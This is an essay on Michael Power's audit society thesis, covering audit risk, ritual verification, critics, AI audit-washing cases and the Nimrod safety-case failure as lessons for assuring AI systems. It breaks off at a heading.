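# Michael Power's audit society thesis applied to AI audits and safety assurance

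## Power's argument: what audits check and whose risk they manage

In an audit, someone other than the person responsible checks something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments and companies extended auditing to hospitals, schools, universities and factories. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), called the result the audit society. He set out the argument in 1994 in *The Audit Explosion*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, and at length in *The audit society* (1999), a book first published in 1997.

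Power argues that audits tend to become what his book's subtitle calls "rituals of verification", valued because they were done, whatever they found. The auditor examines an organisation's paperwork and control systems, but may not examine the hazard that prompted the audit. Outsiders still take comfort from the report, and both the organisation and its auditor gain some protection from blame.

Power's thesis can now be applied to artificial intelligence. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, the European Union requires the largest online platforms to pay for an audit every year, and companies that build the most capable AI models publish reports on how dangerous those models are. These are all forms of assurance, a term that covers the checks, tests, certificates and reports meant to give others justified confidence in a system. Power developed his argument about accountants,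 doctors and lecturers, and it is easiest to follow in those cases.

### The British audit boom

Power wrote about auditing from inside the accounting profession. He is a fellow of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, and when the pamphlet appeared, his post at LSE was named after the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. He observed that since the early 1980s, Britain and North America had added medical, technology, environmental, teaching and value-for-money audits to financial ones.

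Some of this growth came through two public auditors that started work in Britain in 1983, the National Audit Office for central government and the Audit Commission for local authorities. Both had to examine whether public bodies spent money economically, efficiently and effectively as well as lawfully. An auditor can use ledgers and statutes to certify that a council spent its money lawfully. To say whether the council ran an effective library, the auditor first needs some idea of what an effective library is, and then some record that bears on it.

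In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), Power attributed the boom in auditing to new public management, demands for accountability and the rise of quality assurance. New public management was the doctrine that public services should work like businesses, with budgets, contracts and targets for each unit. A minister who has handed spending decisions to hospital managers must still answer for them in Parliament, and an audit lets the minister monitor them from a distance. The demands for accountability came from taxpayers, patients and shareholders, who increasingly expected people with power over their money or their bodies to explain themselves.

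Quality assurance came out of manufacturing. Under British Standard 5750, which dates from 1979 and later served as the model for the international ISO 9000 series, a certifier checks that a firm has written procedures and follows them, but does not test the product. This approach probably did more than the other two pressures to shape what the new audits checked, because it could be applied to any kind of organization, even a school, which can write down its procedures although it has no physical product to test and few financial accounts worth reading.

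LSE describes the outcome as auditing used for governance and control, well beyond its older role of neutrally gathering and evaluating evidence. In the pamphlet, Power was more concerned with how audits changed people's thinking than with how many audits there were. Nurses, lecturers and engineers had begun to see themselves as people who would be audited, and to arrange their work accordingly.

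Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, credited the book with real influence on thinking there and at the Treasury. His testimony comes from a case study for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), through which British funding bodies grade university research. It is slightly weaker evidence because the case study was written to prove impact to an assessor.

### From the work to the system that controls it

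Much of what the public wants checked is hard to judge from outside. An auditor with a few days and no medical training cannot tell whether a consultant diagnosed well, so the auditor checks what is easy to verify, such as whether the hospital has a procedure for reviewing diagnoses, whether the doctors held their review meetings and whether somebody took minutes. Power calls this "control of control", meaning that the auditor checks an organisation's own checking system instead of the activity that the system exists to check.

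In *The Risk Management of Everything*, a lecture to chartered accountants ten years after the pamphlet, Power (2004) gave examples of whole societies also converting dangers in the world into questions about somebody's control system. After the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, the British debate turned to farm management systems. After Harold Shipman, a family doctor, was found to have murdered patients, it turned to the registration and monitoring of doctors. Earthquakes raise questions about building regulation, and terrorism raises questions about the organisation of the security services.

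The conversion is often sensible. No inspector could have sat in Shipman's consulting room, but a monitoring system that compared death rates between doctors might have raised an alarm. The value of such a system depends on whether it generates evidence about the harm itself, as a register of death rates does. A register of which doctors have completed their annual appraisal forms provides such evidence only very indirectly, if at all, yet an auditor can pass both registers in the same words.

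An auditor who checks systems needs traces such as signatures, minutes, logs and written objectives. An organisation that leaves none will fail its audit however good its work is, so organisations learn to leave them. Power uses "auditability" to mean that an organisation has arranged its affairs so that an auditor can check them. Because audits change organisations in this way, he denied that they are passive. In the pamphlet he complained of record-keeping that served only the auditor, and of a drift in which "quality" and "performance" came to mean conformity to a process that an auditor could follow. A lecturer who writes out the learning objectives of a seminar makes it auditable, but this does not show whether the students learn more, which is harder to find out.

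Audits can then fail in two opposite ways. One is decoupling, the separation of a formal procedure from the work it ought to govern. Power took the idea from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt approved structures for legitimacy and carry on underneath as before. For example, a hospital appoints a quality officer who produces a file for the auditor to read, but the surgeons notice very little. The other failure, which Power calls colonisation, occurs when the audit's standards change the work itself. Staff put their effort where the auditor will look, and some of the resulting changes are misdirected. Power drew mainly on British higher education and medicine for both ideas, and Bruen (2010), in a sympathetic review titled *The System Cannot Fail*, still found that Power's book lacked empirical support in places.

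An audit ends in a report, usually brief and written in standard phrases. Power found it ironic that people demand audits in the name of transparency, yet few outsiders ever see how an auditor reached a conclusion. He describes the effect of a clean report as comfort. Its reader learns that an audit took place and that the auditor raised no objection.

This kind of comfort shifts trust to someone else without removing the need for it. A patient who doubts the surgeon but is reassured by the hospital's certificate now trusts the certifier. But whatever made the surgeon's word insufficient, whether money, professional loyalty or error, could also apply to the certifier. Either every auditor has an auditor, or the chain stops at a body that the public trusts without checking. The United States added a link to this chain in 2002, when Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board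 (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

Accountants have long used the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what it does establish. A company's auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which means no error or fraud large enough to matter to a reader. The auditor does not promise that the company is honest, well run or likely to survive the year. Power notes that auditors can close the gap by doing more or by teaching the public to expect less. He also feared that a new kind of gap would open once auditors began to report publicly on control systems, because such systems can make an organisation seem to have more control over events than anybody has.

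In Power's account, people rarely lose faith in auditing when an audited organisation collapses. They blame the particular auditor or gaps in the rules, and the remedy is more auditing. In Britain, after a string of company scandals, the Cadbury committee on corporate governance recommended in 1992 that directors report on their systems of internal control. For Power the classic American case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron failed and auditors had not caught its false accounts. Section 404 of the act requires directors to evaluate their company's controls over financial reporting. Auditors, who already examined the accounts, must also certify how the directors reached that evaluation and give their own opinion on whether the controls work.

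It is less clear that this pattern proves auditing is a ritual. If weak controls let Enron's accounts go wrong, a legislature that had learned from the failure would also require audits of controls. Power reported a rumor from a seminar in spring 2004 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, expected about one in five of the first section 404 opinions to carry a qualification. An expected rate that high suggests that the audits were not expected to be a rubber stamp.

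### The arithmetic of audit risk

Financial auditors have a formula for how far they may lean on a client's controls, and it shows control of control at work in numbers. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the American standard on the subject, defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks write it as a product:

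audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone considers controls. It is higher for the value of a complicated derivative than for a bank balance. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls will fail to prevent or catch a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will also miss it. Auditors can only estimate the first two, which are the company's risks. They can lower detection risk, which is their own, by doing more or better substantive testing. This means testing the figures themselves, for instance by writing to a customer to ask whether the customer owes the money.

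An auditor therefore works backwards from a target audit risk. Suppose the target is 5%, and the auditor sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. After looking at the company's controls, the auditor judges control risk to be 20%, meaning the controls would miss one material misstatement in five. The detection risk the auditor can allow is then 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.20), or 25%. The audit can meet its target even if the auditor's own tests miss a material misstatement one time in four.

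Now suppose the auditor misjudged the controls, and control risk is really 80%. The tests still have a 25% chance of missing a misstatement, so the true audit risk is 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%, four times the target. The audit file will still look in order because its arithmetic is correct.

The next table extends the example to show roughly how much work is involved. It assumes that one item in twenty is wrong, that the auditor picks items at random and recognises any error in them, and that "detection" means finding at least one error.

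| Control risk as the auditor judges it | Detection risk allowed for a 5% target | Items the auditor must test | True audit risk if control risk is really 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 4% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 55 | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 8% |
| 20% | 25% | 28 | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 40% |

The more highly auditors rate a client's controls, the more money they save. This can put pressure on their judgement even when everyone acts in good faith.

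PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling whose text dates from 1983, splits detection risk into the risk that broad comparisons (such as this year's sales against last year's) miss a misstatement and the risk that tests of individual items miss it. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 10% and the risk from the broad comparisons is 30%, the product is 3%, which is below the 5% target. The standard notes that the planned test of individual items may not be necessary in that case. An auditor who rates the controls highly enough can therefore meet the target without sampling the items behind the balance for errors.

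An auditor has to test the controls and gather evidence that they work before relying on them to set control risk below the maximum. The PCAOB also cautions that the product is not a complete mathematical formula, and it labels the control figures in its worked table "subjective". So the formula is best read as a way to structure the auditor's thinking. Even then, it has three weak points that bear on Power's argument.

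Sampling does little to detect omissions. As the PCAOB points out, an auditor who confirms the debts recorded in a company's books will not find debts that the books omit, however large the sample. The worked model assumes that such errors are negligible.

A control is also only loosely tied to the harm it guards against. A payment made without a signature of approval breaches the control but may still be proper. The PCAOB therefore expects breaches to outnumber misstatements. An auditor who counts breaches measures something real, but it is only indirectly related to the misstatements that readers of the accounts care about.

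Multiplying the components has drawn the most criticism. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000), researchers and practitioners object that multiplication implies the components are independent, and that ignoring the dependence between them can bias the estimate. For example, managers of a company that is running out of money have a motive to misstate the accounts, the authority to override the controls, and the opportunity to forge the documents the auditor will ask for. All three risks rise together, so an auditor who estimates each on its own and multiplies them will get too low a number. Defining each risk as conditional on the failure of the earlier safeguards can fix this. The sampling standard defines its terms that way, but a few lines later it refers to them as "these independent risks".

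### Primary and secondary risk

The formula leaves out what happens to the auditor if the opinion is wrong. Power's 2004 lecture, which he expanded into a Demos book of the same title, is about how concern over those consequences came to govern behaviour anyway.

Power began with what he noticed while clearing out twenty years of two accountancy magazines. Articles on financial reporting filled the 1980s issues, and auditing became the main subject in the 1990s. Risk began to appear regularly in the middle of that decade, and by its end the magazines carried more and more comment on the risks to accountancy partnerships themselves. Power rightly called these observations impressionistic, but they introduce a distinction that has lasted.

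Primary risk is the risk of the harm itself, such as a material misstatement in audited accounts, a crash, a discriminatory decision or a dangerous model. Secondary risk is the risk that an organisation or auditor will lose reputation or standing, or be held liable, if harm occurs or blame falls on them. According to Power, "audit risk" originally covered the client's business and the limits of the audit process, but as risk-based methods spread, auditors came to include the risk of losses to themselves. The formal definition in *AS 1101* still covers only the risk of a wrong opinion on misstated accounts. Power's claim is about what firms attend to, and his evidence is their growing interest in practice management, quality control and client selection.

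Managing secondary risk can also reduce primary risk. A firm that fears a lawsuit may test more thoroughly, and negligence law rests largely on the hope that it will. The two goals conflict when a firm can protect itself more easily than it can improve its work. For example, a firm's safest course is to decline a company with chaotic books, even though that company's investors need a competent auditor more than most. Similarly, an audit team with one spare day could investigate an odd-looking contract or document that it followed every required step, and the documentation will be more useful in court.

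Power insisted that this is rational. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed along with its client Enron, and the profession concluded that a handful of employees could destroy a whole firm. Auditors normally ignore small errors as immaterial, but even a minor fine can do disproportionate damage when a reputation is at stake. Shell had learned something similar in 1995, when it planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation. Shell calculated that disposal at sea would do the least environmental harm, but motorists boycotted its petrol stations anyway. An organisation that has been through this will conclude that managing the primary risk well does not protect its reputation.

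Some may dispute the distinction between primary and reputational risk, since damage to a firm's name is the primary risk if that name is its main asset. Power conceded this for companies that depend on their brands, but he kept the distinction for individuals, for whom blame is harmful regardless of the firm's finances. The case for the distinction is stronger still for auditors, because society has given them a monopoly on a task they are supposed to perform for others. If an auditor guards its reputation the way a soft-drinks company guards its brand, there may be nobody managing the investors' risk.

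The harm appears when everybody behaves this way at once. Power gives the example of university lecturers, who risk a complaint and gain nothing by writing frank references for students, so they write bland ones. Each lecturer acts prudently, but employers no longer learn anything from references, and a new trade of consultants grows up to investigate candidates instead. Power reported that the press expected a similar result from Britain's new money-laundering rules, with accountants and lawyers sending the authorities a wave of reports mainly to protect themselves. Inside organisations, he saw staff worry about being seen to break a procedure and lose sight of the danger it was meant to prevent.

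Regulators practised their own form of control of control, called risk-based regulation. An agency sends its inspectors to the firms it considers most dangerous and goes easier on firms whose internal controls look sound. This is a reasonable use of inspectors. Some agencies had also begun to say publicly that they could not prevent every failure. Power thought this was true and also convenient, because it lowered in advance the standard by which the public would judge them.

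Auditors have a reason to write vaguely, because a claimant can later quote any definite statement in a report. Hedging a definite statement with exclusions also makes it safer. The safest wording is what every other firm uses, because a court will find it hard to call that unreasonable. Power predicted that reports would "default to a standardized form with defensive, uninformative wording". He expected auditors to share their honest opinions only in private, or to express them in a code that only insiders could read.

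Accountants tend to blame liability law for this and ask for caps on damages. Power doubted that changing the law would make much difference, because defensive habits had by then become part of how firms and their staff work. He offered no data on this, and some would be useful because the two explanations suggest different remedies. His account of why the habits persist is more persuasive. A firm that starts writing candid reports bears all the legal risk of doing so while its competitors go on as before, so it is not rational for any firm, or even a professional institute, to go first.

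### What Power would keep

On the day Demos published the pamphlet, Power wrote in The Independent that audits, "and often very demanding ones", are needed, and that without strict external oversight both business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had applied one narrow idea of audit too widely and let it displace other ways of holding people to account. He added that anyone who pointed this out was labelled a defender of secretive privileges.

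In the pamphlet he set the narrow idea beside its alternative, as two styles of control:

| The narrow idea of audit | Its alternative |
|---|---|
| Puts performance into numbers | Describes and judges it in words |
| Relies on one measure | Draws on several |
| Outsiders do the checking | The organisation checks itself |
| Works from a distance | Works on the spot |
| Assumes little trust | Assumes a good deal of trust |
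| Imposes discipline | Leaves people autonomy |
| Looks back once the work is done | Follows the work as it happens |
| Leaves judgement to private experts | Opens judgement to public debate |

The British audits of the time mostly fit the left-hand column. A ministry that wants to compare four hundred hospitals needs comparable numbers, and numbers are easier to compare once local detail has been removed. The right-hand column describes something closer to how a good surgical team reviews its own operations, with people who know the work discussing a case soon after it happened and drawing on several kinds of evidence.

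Power wanted a better balance between the table's two columns, and neither is wholly good or bad. High trust, autonomy and internal control also describe the conditions under which Shipman practised. Power granted that professions had historically escaped accountability, and the practices in the left-hand column arose largely because some of them abused that freedom. Features from the two columns can also be combined. An external auditor working on low trust can still use several measures and examine the work while it is going on, and most of Power's later proposals for reform involve some such mixture.

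Power has since softened his position. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he allows that auditing does not inherently subvert the values of the organisations it enters and may add to them. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he takes up three of his critics' complaints about the original argument: that he looked too much at Britain, picked cases in which auditing had already gone wrong, and never explained what keeps the process going.

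## Objections to the argument, and how to tell a working audit from a ritual

Power's critics make two main objections. Some think he lumped together practices that share little besides the name "audit". Others think he relied on British failures and never showed that auditing in general works as he described.

### One word for many practices

In a 1994 book chapter, Power wrote that what auditors did mattered less than how people used the idea of audit. Josephine Maltby, an accounting scholar at the University of York, objected in *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007) that this let him count anything called an audit. Her own examples included a personal trainer's "audit" of a customer's muscles and a Scottish school project in which children carry out a "health audit" of their snacks. If these count in the same way as a bank's audit, some of Power's evidence shows only that the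 word had become fashionable.

Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, also questioned Power's definition and his account of why auditing grew. They ended by considering how auditing might do more good than he allowed. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, looked for the audit society in health care, the police and schools, where they interviewed auditors, inspectors and the people being audited. They concluded that audit was one part of a wider "performance measurement society", in which inspection and self-assessment were also growing. This matters because a school inspector who sits in on a lesson sees the teaching itself, so a theory about people who read files may not apply. But they still found auditing's role in the public sector increasingly questionable and doubted how much it improved services.

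Power replied in 2000 that the word "audit" might have lost some of its importance, but that his arguments also applied to other kinds of monitoring. This answers the charge that he mistook a fashion for a trend, but it makes the problem of definition worse, because the argument now has to cover inspection and self-assessment. It is safer to reserve "audit" for checks by someone other than the person responsible. That definition excludes children who check their own snacks, and it counts a company's assessment of its own product as assurance but not as an audit.

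### Evidence picked from failures

Maltby's more serious objection is to how evidence is gathered. She quotes a 2003 article in which Power wrote that the empirical challenge was to "focus research and data-gathering effort on the evidence of negative consequences". A researcher who follows that advice will find negative consequences whether or not they are typical. Suppose someone collects twenty companies that collapsed soon after an auditor approved their accounts. All twenty audits look like failures, but the collection doesn't show how many other companies corrected their accounts because an auditor objected.

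Social scientists call this mistake selection on the dependent variable, and Maltby reports that Hood and colleagues considered Power's thesis a textbook case of it. Their *Controlling modern government* (2004) compared how developed democracies control their public sectors. According to Maltby, it covered eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. Power had already accepted in 2000 that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the audit boom was not peculiar to Britain.

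This comparison damages the claim that auditing has spread everywhere. It has much less effect on the claim that audits drift away from the hazard, since a country could have few audits, all of them rituals. The second claim is the important one for AI, and Maltby's best evidence against it is a single case. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam, even though Nike had commissioned and paid for the audit.

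Maltby also uses history to argue that people can want audits for good reasons and benefit from them. In the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, each shareholder had one vote, and shareholders without professional training served as auditors. Local newspapers printed the audited accounts, and investors relied on them heavily. By the end of the century a few large investors had bought out the small ones, and they preferred inside knowledge to audits. The audits had served investors who had no other way to find out what was going on. Maltby thinks Power forgets people in that position, such as employees and creditors who could cut their losses if an auditor warned them in time.

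She ends by calling the literature "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable" from doctors, academics and civil servants. That may be fair to some of Power's admirers, but it concerns their motives, and Power had granted from the start that the professions escaped accountability for too long. Her remark that Power's account makes anyone who defends auditing look gullible is more troubling, because it suggests that nothing could count against his thesis.

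### Why people keep auditing

The critics also asked why auditing persists if it does so much damage. In 2024 Power offered his model of the audit trail to answer this and the other complaints. In accounting, an audit trail is the chain of records that leads from a figure in the accounts back to an invoice or a receipt. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* extends the idea to anything an organisation has to report on. Staff first make "primary traces", simple, standardised records such as ticks on a checklist, timesheets or survey answers. The organisation then combines these into an account of its performance, which outsiders may reduce further to a score or a ranking.

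Power's main claim is that making the records changes the people who make them. At first they resist, which he calls "push", because a tick or a number leaves out most of what they do. As they spend more time on the figures, they start to treat them as facts about their work and to enjoy seeing good ones, which he calls "pull". He proposes that pull tends to outweigh push over time, and that people who at first complied under orders end up extending the system without being told to.

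Power gives the example of a university researcher who gets an email from a chief executive, thanking her for research that improved the company's management. Her university must then report on the "impact" of its research. She thinks the idea is crude, but her dean presses her to build a case study around the email. The case study gets the highest score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start coming to her for advice. Eventually she solicits such emails and helps others do the same.

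This process goes faster when people expect blame, because they record more than anyone asks of them, as companies did when they documented their internal controls far beyond what the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required. It also goes faster when the specialists who run the records, such as compliance officers, have power inside the organisation. Staff resist less when the record fits the work. Airline pilots accept checklists because pilots normally design them, and because they tick each box as they carry out the safety check. When a record has little to do with the work, staff may tick the box without doing the task it stands for.

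The pilots' case is probably the most useful part of the model for judging an audit, because the act that reduces the danger also produces the trace. It also helps explain why Power now says that auditing is not inherently pathological. A value such as safety or sustainability gets little attention in an organisation until somebody makes it a routine with records. The records will be crude and may distort the value, but without them it might have no influence at all. Power says that even Sarbanes-Oxley eventually made internal controls visible to the public.

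The model supplies the missing mechanism but adds little evidence. Power describes the story of the researcher as "stylized but not entirely fictional" and presents his propositions as hypotheses for others to test. He suggests measuring, for example, the share of all working time spent representing and evaluating work. He also finds it hard to imagine a setting where the pull of the records would stay weak, and adds that a single counter-example would not necessarily undermine his general argument. This gives some support to Maltby's suspicion.

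### The argument reaches AI

Some writers on AI have turned Power's description of auditing into a recommendation. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes him on auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", then argues that developers should build auditability into their systems. There is good reason to do so, because developers often treat documentation as slow and optional, and an outsider may be unable to find out how a company collected or labelled its training data. Nobody can investigate a biased hiring system whose maker kept no logs. Power's worry applies once developers write documents because an auditor will ask for them. One way to tell whether the records are useful or a ritual is to check whether the developers themselves use them to find faults.

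Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raise a related worry in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a German Marshall Fund policy paper from late 2022. They use "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for an inadequate audit that gives false assurance that a company complies with norms or laws. Their examples include the outside assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires when it settles a privacy case with a company. The assessor compares the company's practices with the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, but the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle showed that courts had ruled against Google several times in the same period, including in cases about possible breaches of federal wiretapping law.

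Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and campaigners. The auditors said in 2020 that some of the company's decisions were "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, later wrote that it had produced important tangible results. However, Facebook alone decided which of the auditors' proposals to adopt.

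Goodman and Trehu want the industry to agree on who audits, what they examine, why and how. That would help with an assessment like Google's, but if Power is right, it would not be enough, because an auditor can apply an agreed standard faithfully and still look only at paperwork. Certifiers for British Standard 5750, for example, applied an agreed standard but did not test the product. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, even warn that the "standardising grip" of traditional auditors may crush more ambitious methods.

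Power (2022), in *Theorizing the economy of traces*, called his original theory "analog" and said it needed restating because of digital platforms, which record nearly everything. Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, considered what happens when auditors use algorithms to check companies that run on algorithms. He thinks this may be more efficient but fears that the audit will become one more app attached to the client's systems. The evidence would then no longer be independent of the client, and the human auditor would be left to look after models and their decisions. At the extreme, auditing would refer only to itself, while the underlying algorithms stayed beyond audit and human understanding.

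The formula for audit risk shows why independence matters. In the earlier example, a control risk of 20% and a detection risk of 25% gave an audit risk of 5%. If the auditor's software draws all its data from the client's system and therefore misses every error that the client's controls missed, detection risk rises to 100% and audit risk to 20%. Even millions of such tests would not lower either risk.

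Power calls these ideas provocations. The claim that algorithms are beyond audit is too strong if it means that nobody can check what they do. An auditor can test a system's decisions without understanding how it reaches them. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2016 reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict who will reoffend. The value of such a test depends on the cases it covers, and it may not reveal how the system will behave in new ones.

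### Six questions for any audit

Any audit can easily be made to fit Power's argument. A clean audit report can be read as comfort, and a critical one that leads to little change can be read as a formality. If both results confirmed the thesis, it would not help distinguish a working audit from a ritual. Power did not propose the six questions this report uses as a test below, but each concerns a point in his account where an audit can stop addressing the hazard.

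| Question | Counts for the thesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor examine? | Only policies, paperwork and control systems | The hazard itself, or records that measure it |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The organisation under audit, which can replace a strict auditor | People exposed to the harm, or a body that acts for them |
| Is failure possible? | The criteria are so loose that any organisation can pass | The criteria are firm, and some organisations fail |
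| What follows a bad finding? | A promise, or more paperwork | The organisation has to fix the problem, stop or pay |
| Does anyone later compare findings with outcomes? | No, or only after a scandal | Yes, routinely, and auditors answer for their mistakes |
| Who can use the report? | Mainly the organisation and its auditor, as protection from blame | People at risk, who can understand it and act on it |

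What the auditor examines matters most, because it determines whether the audit tests the system itself or only the organization's internal controls, which Power calls "control of control". One useful test is whether a dangerous system could have produced the same records. Doctors' appraisal forms fail this test because a dangerous doctor could complete them satisfactorily, while a register of death rates largely passes.

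Payment matters because of secondary risk. An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to avoid offending it, but Nike's auditor reported the danger anyway. Payment by the client alone is therefore weak evidence that an audit is a ritual. The evidence is stronger if strict auditors later lose business.

A low failure rate is also ambiguous. It can mean that auditors pass everyone, or that organisations fixed their problems before the auditor arrived, in which case the audit worked. Measuring the hazard before and after would help to distinguish the two. An audit's criteria are easier to judge than its failure rate. A company that is measured against its own goals, as Google was, can pass by setting goals it already meets.

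Facebook's audit shows the need to ask separately whether an audit's findings have consequences. The auditors were free to criticise the company and did so, which counts against the thesis, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on their findings. The decoupling happened after an honest examination.

Comparing audit results with outcomes matters because, as Power describes, people can come to trust a figure through repetition, whether or not it is accurate. The comparison is difficult when the harm is rare. If a disaster happens once in thirty years, an auditor may retire before anyone can tell whether the warnings or the clean reports were right. Near misses can provide evidence sooner, as can faults planted to test whether the auditor finds them.

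Publishing an audit report may not be enough for people to use it. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but Goodman and Trehu found that readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the result on its website. An applicant who signed might not be free to discuss it. By contrast, Oldham's small shareholders could read the accounts in the newspaper, and they had votes.

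The answers will often conflict, and combining them into a score would hide the ones that matter. A disaster after a clean report does not by itself show that the audit was a ritual. An audit that meets a 5% risk target will still sometimes miss a serious error, and an auditor who tests the right thing badly is incompetent, which calls for a different remedy. The thesis gains most support where auditors could have examined the hazard but checked the paperwork instead, and kept doing so because it suited both them and their clients. Evidence against it would be auditors who test the hazard year after year, fail some organisations, and reach findings that later events confirm.

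## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and AI developers

Britain expects whoever runs a nuclear plant, a railway or a military aircraft to make a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation responsible writes the argument or pays for it, so a safety case is not an audit. AI researchers and developers took up the method in 2024. The method's best-documented failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, the year after the fleet's safety case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died.

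### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a doctors' surgery wants an AI system to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. The top claim of its safety case is that the system is acceptably safe for this job at this surgery. The main hazard is that the system puts an urgent message in the routine pile. The argument therefore splits the top claim into two parts. The first is that the system rarely makes this mistake, and the second is that a nurse who reads the routine pile every afternoon will catch the mistakes it does make. The surgery gathers evidence for the first part by running the system on 200 old messages that doctors had judged urgent, and the system gets all of them right. Its evidence for the second part is the nurse's rota.

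The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that misses 1.5% of urgent messages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 200 right. If ten urgent messages arrive each week, that system would miss about eight a year, so patients would depend heavily on the nurse to catch them. But the rota shows only that somebody was due to read the pile. A count of the mistakes the nurse caught would be much better evidence. Setting out the argument in steps helps a reader find weak points like this one.

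The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the body that regulates British military flying, explains how safety cases spread. Until 1974, British safety law mostly told each industry which precautions to take, and the rules could not keep up with new technology. Later laws set goals and left operators to show how they met them. Safety cases became compulsory offshore after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wrote that in a safety case the operator "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. On this view, the case is written first for the operator, who should learn something from writing it, and only second for the regulator.

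### What happened to the Nimrod

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 for the British government. His inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), had no statutory powers and worked in Ministry of Defence premises with some ministry staff. But Hugh Pennington wrote in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, that the report's conclusions and its naming of incompetent people left no doubt about its independence.

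In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, reached a compartment in the lower fuselage and met a very hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages, adding the original duct in about 1969, an extension to it in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case was the best chance to notice the combined danger.

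Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was in both groups.

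At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then had to deal with the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "Tolerable".

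So somebody had put the fatal hazard on the list. A reader who reached H73 could have asked why a fire next to a fuel tank had no classification, and an engineer who then went to look at the aircraft would have found that much of the safety case was false. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of the errors:

| What the safety case's authors wrote | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
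| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

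Some of these errors are ordinary incompetence, but the sign-off is better evidence for Power's thesis. The first of the six questions is what the auditor examined. QinetiQ, the closest thing the Nimrod had to an auditor, examined very little beyond what BAE presented at the meetings.

According to Haddon-Cave, nobody objected because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", as it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. The project team had given the job to a fairly junior manager with little supervision. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, were best placed to object, but they had no part in the work and few knew the safety case existed. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

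The ministry was also trying to cut the cost of supporting its equipment by 20% in five years. The review's chapter on this period, *XV230 Chapter 13*, describes how safety stopped being the top priority. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, before the safety case was complete, but nobody treated it as the "wake up call" it should have been.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. BAE first responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is fair for the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave himself gave only the most likely source. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and a proper assessment of H73 would have had to deal with fuel from any source.

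### Paper safety

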